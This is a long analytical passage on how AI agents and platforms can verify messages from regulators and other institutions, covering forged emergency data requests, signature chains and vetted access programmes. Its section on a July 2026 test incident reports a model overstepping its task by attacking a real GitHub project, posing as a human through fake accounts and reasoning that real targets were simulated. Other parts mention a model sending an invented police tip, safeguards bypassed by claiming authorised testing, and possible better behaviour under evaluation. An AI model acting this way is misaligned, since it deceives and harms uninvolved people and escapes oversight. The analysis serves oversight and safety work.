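A language model reads the email as text, and a forger can write the same text as the regulator. A letterhead, a case number and a formal tone provide almost no evidence that the email is genuine, because a competent forger includes them as reliably as a real official does. The agent may catch a clumsy forgery by its mistakes, but the absence of mistakes is hardly evidence that a message is genuine.

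Private details are not much better proof of identity. *FBI Hackers Say They Won’t Publish Massive Trove of FBI Employee Data* (Cox, 2026) reports that ShinyHunters stole data on "all FBI employees", including addresses and details about their spouses. *Hackers Claim They Stole a Directory of 135,000 UK Police Contacts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that another group claimed to have taken 135,000 records from a British police platform. Someone who knows an officer's name and phone number may be that officer or someone who bought the stolen data.

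A secret password in the email would work only until somebody else read it. A cryptographic signature is safer, because people who see it cannot use it to sign anything new. A separate program has to check the signature, since the model cannot do so by reading it, and the program must use a key that did not come from the sender. A forger could type "signature verified" at the top of the email, so the result has to reach the model through a channel the sender cannot write to, such as a field that only the retailer's mail software can fill in.

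*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two AI agents, one acting for a hospital and one for an insurer. If the agents can't prove whom they represent, a malicious agent can pose as the hospital and submit false claims. The insurer's agent may also reject valid claims because it doubts where they came from. An agent that distrusts every official message would likewise reject a real warning about a dangerous toy.

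### Borrowed names and hijacked mailboxes

Criminals already impersonate institutions on a large scale. Debunk.org's *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* describes a network of more than 1,100 Facebook and Instagram pages that posed as Interpol, Europol, the FBI, the European Central Bank, national police forces and financial regulators. Some pages represented invented law firms and "compensation centres". The network ran over 50,000 advertisements linked to about 460 web domains, and offered refunds to people who had already lost money to fraud. Those who responded had to enter personal data. Someone posing as a lawyer or cybercrime officer then contacted them and demanded a fee to release the nonexistent refund.

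Debunk.org sent Meta 105 reports about the network, and Meta removed 874 pages and 29,156 advertisements. Individual advertisements often ran for only 6 to 15 hours, while Meta took 75 hours on average to decide on Debunk.org's reports, so many advertisements must have ended before Meta acted. The network did not need access to any police system because its victims could not easily check a name and a logo.

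This fraud is more dangerous when it targets companies that hold customer data. American technology companies usually require a warrant or subpoena before they give police a customer's data. In an emergency, any police force can ask for immediate access without one, as KrebsOnSecurity (2022) explains. These emergency data requests can save a kidnapped child, so companies can't refuse them all. But the requests often arrive by email, and the sender has a good excuse to demand an answer before anyone checks the request.

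The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that criminals were sending fake emergency data requests from hijacked government email accounts. One seller claimed to control government accounts from more than 25 countries. Another offered U.S. government email addresses along with real, stolen subpoenas to copy, and a third taught the method for $100. PayPal refused a forged request about a child trafficking investigation that included a case number and a legal code.

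The FBI advised companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, check that the legal references fit the country, and contact the sender and the authority if they had doubts. Language models have probably weakened the check on legal references, since they can cite the right statute for almost any country. Replying to the sender is useless if a criminal controls the mailbox, so it is much better to call the authority on a number from an independent directory. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) notes that the FBI also urged police departments and governments to secure their own email.

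The fraud has continued. In September 2026 the financial company Revolut confirmed that it had given customer data to criminals who wrote from a real government domain. *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* (Martin, 2026) reports that the data included passport copies, verification selfies, bank statements and transaction histories. Many of the affected customers worked in cryptocurrency, which makes their home addresses valuable to robbers. Revolut said only a limited number of customers were affected.

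Other companies fell for weaker forgeries. Jacobs reports in *Hackers are pretending to be cops* that the cable company Charter Communications took only minutes to give a man's home address and phone numbers to someone posing as a Florida police officer. Verizon gave a woman's address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who used a ProtonMail address, which anyone can open. 404 Media reports that he then drove, armed with a knife, to where he believed she lived. Checking the sender's domain would have exposed the request to Verizon as fake, but not the one to Revolut.

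A member of the group behind the Charter fraud claimed that it had made as many as 500 such requests and earned more than 18,000 dollars in one month. The member may have exaggerated, and the known cases don't show what share of all emergency requests are forged. But the group's material shows how phone checks can fail. TechSpot describes a video of a call in which a company's employee tried to verify a fake subpoena, and a recording of an Amazon employee calling to confirm an email request. The recordings came from the forgers, so the callers had presumably reached them instead of the police.

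### How platforms recognise trusted flaggers

A platform that receives a priority notice can look up the organisation on the European Commission's public list, but it must also verify that the organisation sent the notice. The 2025 reports by HateAid and REspect! im Netz describe how platforms do this.

| Platform | How it identifies a trusted flagger |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Closed portal that only verified flaggers can enter |
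| TikTok | TikTok account that the company has verified |
| X | Account registered for the purpose, but no password-protected portal |
| YouTube | Separate verified account, used with YouTube's reporting forms |
| Quora | Ordinary form on which senders can state that they are trusted flaggers |
| Telegram, Reddit, SoundCloud, Steam | Ordinary form, with no separate channel in 2025 |

Meta contacted HateAid after its certification to set up access to the portal. For TikTok and X, HateAid created accounts and told the companies the account names and email addresses. Some pornography sites have no reporting form, so HateAid writes to the address in the site's legal notice or, if there is none, to the company that hosts the site. REspect! spent October 2024 to January 2025 arranging channels with the platforms before it could send its first notice as a trusted flagger.

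A login shows that the sender has the password, but not that a particular employee had authority to send a particular notice. TikTok, X and two of Google's forms also require a "digital signature", which on a web form usually means typing one's name. The REspect! report doesn't mention Quora checking the status that senders claim.

These methods may be adequate if accreditation only gives notices priority. A thief who took over HateAid's account at X would get notices read sooner, but X should still reject the false ones. The same theft does much more damage if the platform defers to the flagger, or if the thief can also use the account to request personal data.

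Accounts also become impractical when there are many receivers. If 90 institutions each had to register with 1,000 shops, they would need 90,000 accounts. Each institution could instead use a single credential, a digitally signed statement that any shop's software can check.

### A chain of signatures

To sign a message digitally, an institution uses two matching keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the message with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed a character of the message since. With three linked signatures, the regulator could prove all four claims about its warning.

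1. The accrediting body signs a credential for the regulator. It contains the regulator's name, its public key, its field (product safety) and an expiry date. The shop's software already has the accrediting body's public key from an official source, so it can confirm that the regulator exists and holds the status.
2. The regulator signs a delegation to one of its officers, or to an AI agent that it runs. The delegation contains the delegate's own public key and the permitted tasks. For example, an officer may send warnings about toys until the end of March but may not request customer data.
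3. The officer signs the message itself, which includes the shop's name, the product and batch number, the action requested, a unique serial number, the time of sending and an expiry time. A copy sent to another shop will contain the wrong recipient, and the serial number exposes a second copy sent to the same shop.
4. The shop's software checks all three signatures and then consults the revocation lists. These show whether the accrediting body has withdrawn the regulator's status, whether the regulator has withdrawn the officer's authority and whether anyone has reported a key stolen.

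The software then gives the agent the result in a separate field, together with the officer's permissions. In the bear example, the email asks the shop to remove the listing and send 312 names. Even if all the signatures are valid, the officer isn't permitted to request the names, so the software can reject that part before the agent reads the officer's arguments for it. South and colleagues recommend dividing the work this way. They consider instructions in ordinary language too ambiguous to be the only control, whereas conventional software can enforce a precise list of permissions even if someone has tricked the model.

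The delegation must also stay narrow when the officer passes it on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, describes credentials whose cryptography prevents a delegate from granting more than it received. An officer with authority over toys could let an AI agent send warnings about toys, but not about heaters. The survey also describes VERA, a system that can revoke one link in a network of delegations without disabling everything connected to it. If two departments share an agent and one withdraws its permission, the agent can still work for the other.

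Another system in the survey, SAGA, separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of the requests that follow. This would suit accredited institutions well, because the retailer could let a regulator write to its urgent inbox without having to carry out the regulator's requests.

Revocation requires balancing security against availability. If the shop downloads the list once a day, a thief can use a key for up to 24 hours after the regulator reports it stolen. Checking the list for every message prevents this delay, but it lets an attacker who disables the list's server stop real warnings from being verified. The agent should treat a message as unverified while the list is unavailable. It can still search for evidence, alert its owner and briefly pause sales, since none of these depends heavily on who sent the warning.

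### How much of this exists

The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) is the closest thing to a worldwide credential for institutions. It builds on the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that identifies companies and other organisations in financial transactions. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which the Financial Stability Board founded in 2014, runs the system. The vLEI adds digital signatures that prove an organisation's identity and a person's role in it, as NordLEI's *Global vLEI requalified as QVI under new identity* explains. According to GLEIF's *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025), the credentials form a chain from a common root, can require several signatures, and allow organisations to replace and recover their keys. A verifier can see at once whether a credential has been revoked.

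The ordinary LEI is well established, with nearly 3 million active at the end of 2025, but the signed version, the vLEI, is still mostly being tested. GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* lists six new vLEI issuers, along with pilot projects and hackathons that drew 110 entries. The European Banking Authority tested the vLEI for signing banks' regulatory reports and found that it met the basic requirements. A-Team Insight quotes GLEIF's chief executive, Alexandre Kech, as saying that adoption was at an "early stage". *JV including Toppan wins subsidy for PoC to use vLEIs* (Burt, 2026) reports that a Japanese joint venture won a subsidy in September 2026 to try out the vLEI for checking exporters in Osaka.

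*Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF has also proposed the vLEI for AI agents, to establish who sent an agent, what it may do and for how long. But the identifier does not certify competence. Both the market regulator and the manufacturer of a rival bear can get one. A Digital Services Coordinator would therefore have to issue a further credential for trusted flagger status and link it to the organisation's identifier.

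The European Union is building its own system. According to GLEIF's *The LEI*, it will start introducing digital identity wallets for citizens in December 2026. These are apps that store and present official credentials. A citizen's wallet could help identify an officer, but it would not by itself prove that the officer is authorised to act for a regulator. The European Business Wallet is meant for organisations. According to *Unlocking the Full Potential of European Business Wallets with the LEI* (Kech, 2026), its EU-wide adoption should begin in 2028. Large pilots are under way.

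South and colleagues' proposal would require less new infrastructure, because it extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "log in with" buttons and calendar permissions. It uses three digital records, called tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the user's AI agent, and the user signs the third to authorise the agent. This third token refers to the other two and can include the agent's permissions, an expiry time and an address for checking whether the token has been revoked. If a market regulator used an AI agent to send its warnings, the officer in charge would be the user.

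The underlying protocols are widely used, but the tokens for agents are a proposed design that the paper does not test in practice. OpenID Connect also generally relies on a central provider to issue and validate tokens, and that provider could learn which institution is contacting whom. South and colleagues point out that independent credentials can reveal less but have less mature tools for renewal and revocation. They expect a mix of the two to be the most practical.

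An AI developer could start more simply by giving each institution a registered account, as Meta does, and having its own software attach the verified identity to messages sent through that account. This would work for a few dozen institutions and one developer, but it would not help the retailer's agent verify an email from a regulator that has no account with that developer.

### What a valid signature leaves open

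A signature proves that someone used the right key. If a thief steals an officer's key on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, the thief can sign valid warnings all weekend. Closed portals have the same weakness because criminals can take over official accounts, as The National CIO Review's *Hackers Masquerading as Cops Exploit Loophole in Big Tech Data Requests* points out. Requiring two officers to sign a serious request makes theft harder, and narrow permissions limit what a thief can do.

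An officer's signing key should also be on a device that is separate from the mail server and needs the officer's approval for each message. In November 2021, intruders used the FBI's own server to send false warnings of a cyberattack from a genuine FBI address (Fordham University, *Compromised FBI Email Server Used to Send Spam Messages*, 2021). If that server had signed all outgoing mail automatically, the false warnings would have carried valid signatures.

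Officials can also be dishonest. The National CIO Review reports that hackers approached police officers whose personal data had leaked. One officer allegedly considered lending them his official account in return for a share of the profits and the removal of his data from a website. A signature can't prevent this, but unlike a shared office login, it records whose key signed the request, so investigators know where to begin.

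Honest mistakes are probably the most common problem, and verifying the sender doesn't catch them. AGCOM knew that an accredited sender had entered Google's address in Piracy Shield, and the block still cut off Google Drive. Similarly, if a regulator signs a warning that contains the wrong batch number, the signature will still be valid.

Proof of identity can therefore help much more with requests for customers' addresses than with warnings. Suppose 95 per cent of emails in the regulator's name are genuine, 90 per cent of its genuine warnings are correct, and forged warnings are always false. An unsigned warning then has an 85.5 per cent chance of being correct (0.95 × 0.9). If signatures raise the share of genuine emails to 99.9 per cent, that chance rises to only 89.9 per cent, because the regulator still makes mistakes. But when an email requests customers' addresses, the risk of sending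 them to a fraudster falls from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. In the earlier example of 1,000 shops, fraudsters would get the details of 312 people instead of 15,600.

Even then, a verified regulator may have no legal right to the addresses, and no signature can settle that.

### The cost of signing

Signatures require continuing work. An institution has to protect its keys, replace them when staff leave and have someone available at night to report a stolen key. It also has to renew its LEI every year. A national financial regulator can assign this work to its IT department, but a hotline with four employees may have nobody to do it. HateAid's accreditation took eight months and brought no funding, and managing keys would add more work.

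The system also covers few public bodies. GLEIF counted about 6,800 government entities and 84 international organisations among LEI holders in the second quarter of 2026, roughly 0.2 per cent of all active identifiers. These bodies hold the ordinary LEI, so the number that could sign a message with a vLEI may be far smaller.

Poorer countries would probably be the last to adopt such credentials. GLEIF's annual report describes adoption of the LEI in South America, the Middle East and Africa as early-stage, and all six vLEI issuers that joined in 2025 are in the Asia-Pacific region. Issuers based in Europe generated 81 per cent of GLEIF's fee revenue, while those outside Europe, Asia and the Americas generated 0.5 per cent. An issuer's location is only a rough guide to where its users are, because organisations can register with an issuer abroad.

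If AI agents ignored unsigned messages, they would treat a correct but unsigned warning from a small country's regulator like an anonymous tip. Exempting such countries from signing would let forgers pose as their regulators. One criminal offered government mailboxes from more than 25 countries, so a forger might be able to get one from an exempt country.

Shared services could reduce the cost. An accrediting body could run a portal that signs small institutions' messages once they log in with a security device. Networks such as INHOPE could do the same for their member hotlines. But an attacker who broke into the portal could write in the name of every member, so each institution should still confirm serious requests itself.

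Agents also need a way to handle unsigned messages from institutions that have no access to these services. The retailer's agent can call the regulator to confirm the warning. This takes longer than checking a signature, but the regulator only has to answer the phone. The agent should not ask the shop's owner to approve every unsigned message. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get too many approval requests start granting them without reading them.

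## What AI developers grant to verified institutions

A developer can vet an institution once, before any message arrives, and write its privileges into an account, a contract or a testing agreement, so the model doesn't have to judge credentials claimed in a message. Developers already do this for customers who need help that is otherwise restricted and for government bodies that test their models. EU law has also created a formal route for sending reports about the models to a regulator instead of the developer.

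### Alarms about the model itself

Suppose the child-protection hotline discovers that a popular image generator produces pictures of child abuse if a user words the request in a certain way. The hotline would be reporting a fault in the model rather than a single picture, and the model may keep producing such pictures until the developer fixes it.

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, gives special status to reports about models from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms. Members need up-to-date expertise and must have no conflicts of interest with AI providers,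 and each publishes a declaration of interests. They may not take instructions from anyone, a much stricter rule than the one for trusted flaggers.

Under Article 90, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities high enough to meet those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the developer. The alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 members take part.

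After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request measures. It may also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which obliges the developer to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. The Commission may also do nothing, so an alert, like a trusted flagger's notice, is not an order. But unlike a platform judging a notice about its own service, the Commission has no product to defend and has legal powers over the developer. The overview that artificialintelligenceact.eu published in July 2026, when the panel was five weeks old, mentions no alert.

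The hotline has no seat on the panel, so it would probably write to the developer. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for such reports that depends little on who sends them. Reporters would use a standard form for flaws in AI models, and developers would run disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Shared infrastructure would pass each report on to everyone it concerns, since several developers' models may have the same flaw.

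If the report form asks for the exact prompt, the sender's status matters less, because the developer can enter the prompt and see what the model produces. Reports about child abuse images are an exception. In many countries, a hotline would commit a crime by generating such images to show that the model can produce them, so the developer may have to act on the hotline's description alone. That is a reason to give a hotline's reports about these images extra weight.

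Developers' access programmes concentrate on what an institution may do with the model, although a priority channel for hotlines or police would be simple to set up. OpenAI's terms for cybersecurity customers, for instance, require them to report misuse immediately but don't commit OpenAI to answering them faster. Institutions can also learn late about problems that affect them. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) mentions a test in which one of Anthropic's Claude models used a public tip form to send Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

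### Restricted help for vetted users

An ordinary AI assistant will often refuse when a police force asks it to take apart malicious software. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because the abilities that help a defender fix a flaw also help a criminal exploit it. Stating a rank in the conversation should not lift the block. According to Bot Mutiny, the security company CrowdStrike found that four hacking groups had used Claude and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in attacks between May and August 2026. The groups often got past the safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security testing.

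Developers therefore check the customer outside the conversation. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 OpenAI was extending the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. They could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer legitimate security requests. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

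To get access, an organisation fills in a form about itself and its intended use, and a representative shows a government-issued identity document. OpenAI's terms as of August 2026 allow "legitimate, defensive, and authorized" security work, including taking apart malicious software, so the police force in the example could qualify. The terms forbid attacking live systems without authorisation, stealing passwords and helping sanctioned organisations.

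OpenAI approves specific accounts, access keys and users. The customer may give access only to staff who need it and is responsible for everything they do with it. If a breach of the terms harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on liability. Government bodies are exempt where the law forbids them to accept this. A bank can accept that clause, but the risk might deter a hotline with four employees from signing.

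OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion, without a refund, if it considers this necessary to protect its services or its business. Giving false information on the form is a material breach. The terms include nothing like the complaint and dispute procedures in the Digital Services Act, so a vetted institution has less protection against OpenAI than an ordinary Instagram user has against Meta.

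Government status brings extra restrictions as well as access. OpenAI's additional terms for government users limit them to lawful defensive work for an approved government mission, a government system or protected infrastructure. The terms exclude offensive operations even if the law governing the agency permits them. A contractor may use the access only for the approved government work, not for other purposes such as its own corporate security. By late November, OpenAI was asking every applicant, on the form in *Request Daybreak Access*, whether it was a government entity or working for one.

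Anthropic runs a similar programme. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three levels: Defense, Red Team and Specialized (Blanco, 2026, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*). A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Customers at every level can use Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, and the company relaxes the filters that would otherwise stop security work. In exchange, customers accept closer monitoring, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

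Exchanging filtering for monitoring makes sense because a filter evaluates each request separately, with little context, and will turn away many honest defenders. With monitoring, the developer can compare a month of activity with what the customer said on the form. But monitoring detects misuse after the first harmful answer, so it suits cases where one answer can do only limited damage.

A single answer is more dangerous in biology, where a few pages of instructions could help somebody make a pathogen. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic developed a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September. At that time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to admit others in the US and abroad. An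 expert Finnish laboratory would have had to wait because of its location. Nationality can be a sensible security condition, but it is unrelated to a laboratory's competence.

The early customers also tended to be large. SecurityBrief UK names 16 of the first organisations to support OpenAI's programme, and seven of them are banks or asset managers, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Their systems matter to millions of people, so the choice is defensible, but it repeats the pattern among trusted flaggers, where organisations with money and staff get the status most easily.

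Developers can also change their usage rules for a particular government customer. Anthropic announced in June 2024 that its contracts with selected agencies could include exceptions, for example to permit the analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. Such exceptions depend on the agency's mission and legal powers, and an agency may want broader exceptions than the developer will grant.

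### Access for testers

Government testers need riskier access than vetted customers do. They ask developers to switch off a model's safeguards so they can find out what it could do for a determined attacker. The best-known tester of this kind is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department. It gets its access under voluntary agreements with developers, according to CTech. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

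Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides whether to submit a model for testing. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, which had not happened before, according to Jones. AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model in the same week. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it, and critics of trusted flaggers worry about the same kind of dependence.

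Some tests need legal permission that developers cannot give. British law makes it a crime to create or possess child abuse images, including artificial ones, so a developer might break the law by testing whether its model can produce them. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests under safeguards. With that authority, the foundation could demonstrate a fault in an image generator instead of only describing it.

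### The July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, an AI model that AISI was testing attacked a real software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers gave seven models a security challenge in a simulated computer network and ran it 122 times. The models had open internet access because a human attacker would have it. The developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity were off, and AISI was entitled to disable them as a trusted testing partner.

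AISI counted 19 actions that models took on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent).

In the most serious run, the testers' instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the solution. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the simulated network contacted GitHub. It concluded that the machine might download software from a certain project there, and set out to put malicious code into that project, which belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

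Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 then opened a GitHub account through the anonymity network Tor, proposed its malicious code as an improvement and emailed the project's maintainers, posing as a human user. An outside developer ran other code from the same account in a sealed environment and warned the maintainers. The model then created another false identity to vouch for the change. The maintainers never accepted it, and the run ended when the model used up its text budget.

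AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving through Tor on the morning of 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. Its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI admits that avoiding harm depended in several cases on alert people rather than on any technical barrier.

The institute took part of the blame. It had accepted the risk of giving weaker models open internet access and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had also not told the models to stay off the internet or not to deceive people, because it had not thought this necessary. The faulty instructions do not explain everything, since in some runs a model overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

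Outside experts disagreed about how badly the institute had erred. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the incident with other tests that had reached the internet and said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice". These views are compatible if Hobbhahn was defending the decision to test under permissive conditions and Martin was criticising the failure to monitor the test.

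### What Anthropic and the institute concluded

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, which was about how to evaluate capable agents safely. On 23 October, Anthropic addressed the model's behavior in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines the nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped. The company called the conduct in the GitHub run "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen the model try to manipulate real people in this way.

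Anthropic also replayed the run many times without a real internet connection, starting from different points and sometimes editing the record that the model saw. Bot Mutiny gives the results.

| Start of the replay | Edit to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early | None | Model began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early | Its earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Model began the attack in 13% |
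| Middle or late | None | Model stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late | The record now showed that the developers were real | Model stopped by itself in 5% |

Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, because thinking about real people beforehand prevented most attacks, but evidence about real people stopped almost none that were already under way. An institution with access to such a model therefore needs someone who can cut the connection, since an explanation will probably come too late. Anthropic acknowledges that the replays are limited, because a Claude model invented the replies from the simulated internet and other models did much of the scoring.

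AISI ran its own experiments in simulated versions of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for this. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 was the clearest case.

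This makes it hard to excuse the model by saying it thought it was in a test. If it honestly could not tell whether the target was real, it should have made mistakes in both directions. According to Bot Mutiny, the model's incorrect justifications always implied that the target was simulated, never that it was real. AISI considers "motivated reasoning" a possible explanation but says it would need information about the model's training to confirm it.

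The newer Claude models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of Anthropic's replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement. AISI points out that the newer models also remarked more often that they were being evaluated, so they may have behaved better because they thought they were being tested. The available tests cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the lower figures are not a good reason for a developer to relax its conditions for testers.

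The incident exposes a gap in every privilege that rests on vetting, because vetting screens users but does not change how the model behaves. Even if identity checks cut the share of users planning an attack from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the model itself would be no safer. AISI had no bad intentions, yet Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs. The test was unusually permissive and partly faulty, so that rate does not carry over to ordinary security work. But a bank's security team that uses a model with relaxed filters has a milder version of the same problem.

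A developer could lift the filters that block a request and keep the ones that raise an alarm. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, its public model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately if they had been on. AISI has since decided to make researchers justify internet access, to add live monitoring and to check that each task has a permitted solution. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Developers could require every tester, regardless of reputation, to adopt these measures as a condition of access.

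### When a government wants fewer limits

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed over limits on the department's use of Claude. The department used Claude on classified networks and wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts what the department's contractors may use. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation while it heard the case.

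The department argued that the law already governs surveillance and weapons, and that elected officials should decide on lawful military operations without asking a supplier. This argument has some merit, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a limit inside a system that soldiers depend on could hinder them in circumstances that nobody foresaw when the contract was written. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to select targets without a human, and that the law did not yet adequately address AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of someone's life.

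The department has authority over what the armed forces do, but this does not oblige a company to supply a tool for all of it, just as the financial regulator's authority over investment firms does not entitle it to a retailer's chairs. The department could buy from someone else, and OpenAI reached an agreement with it within hours of the deadline the department had given Anthropic. A refusal to sell therefore does the state little harm while there are rival suppliers, but it would do much more if only one company had a model good enough for the task.

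Punishing a company for a refusal also affects how it responds to later requests. According to Jones, the Trump administration banned exports of the earlier generation of Mythos over the summer because the Department of Commerce feared that users could bypass its safeguards. The administration later restored access. The ban may have been justified, but a company that has been through both episodes in one year will think hard before declining the next informal request, whatever it thinks of the reasons.

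### When a government wants a pause

That request came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones. On 3 December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their research on cryptography. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it.

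*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had themselves warned the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused.

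On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) confirming that both had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

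They justified the research as a way to give defenders time and announced no pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. In effect, they accepted most of the NSA's report, agreeing that the findings were dangerous in the wrong hands, but publicly argued against its request.

The first argument for compliance is that the NSA has some of the world's best codebreakers and secret information about what other states can do, which neither company can match. On Raz's account of authority, someone in this situation might do better by following a directive than by relying on their own judgement. A pause is also reversible, unlike the theft of an attack. If a month's delay causes defenders one unit of harm and a theft would cause 20, the pause is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of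 theft by more than 5 percentage points.

The companies doubt two of the numbers in this calculation. If a rival would make the same discovery anyway in half the cases, the theft adds only half as much harm, so to be worthwhile the pause has to lower the chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points. The delay may also do more than one unit of harm, because defenders cannot replace a weak system until someone tells them it is weak. The NSA's expertise in codes does not make it an authority on how quickly banks and hospitals can replace their software.

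The agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could also benefit from a weakness that only it and two companies know about, for as long as nobody fixes it. On 2 December it publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, which is evidence against that motive. But the companies could not have known in advance that it would do so, and a developer's policy has to work for agencies that behave worse.

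Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. The public learned of the request from a newspaper. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of it as smart and proactive. It is necessary to keep a weakness in encryption secret, but much harder to defend hiding an agency's ability to hold back a model, because customers, competitors and courts cannot contest a decision they don't know about.

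A developer should handle the two disputes differently. When an agency with real expertise asks for a short pause, the developer can reasonably agree first and argue afterwards, if the pause has an end date and the agency puts its legal basis in writing before any extension. When an agency asks it to drop a limit, the developer has to argue first, because the people the limit protects may not be able to undo what happens once it is removed.

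## Auditing, suspending and withdrawing the privilege

OpenAI can end a vetted customer's access at its own discretion. A trusted flagger has more protection, because only the Digital Services Coordinator that awarded its status can revoke it, and the coordinator must let the flagger respond first. But someone first has to detect that the flagger's notices are poor, and the public records are badly suited to that.

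### How a trusted flagger can lose its status

Article 22, whose wording is in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, sets out the procedure.

1. A platform learns that a flagger has sent "a significant number of insufficiently precise, inaccurate or inadequately substantiated notices". It must pass this information to the coordinator, with explanations and supporting documents. Users' complaints about removals are one possible source.
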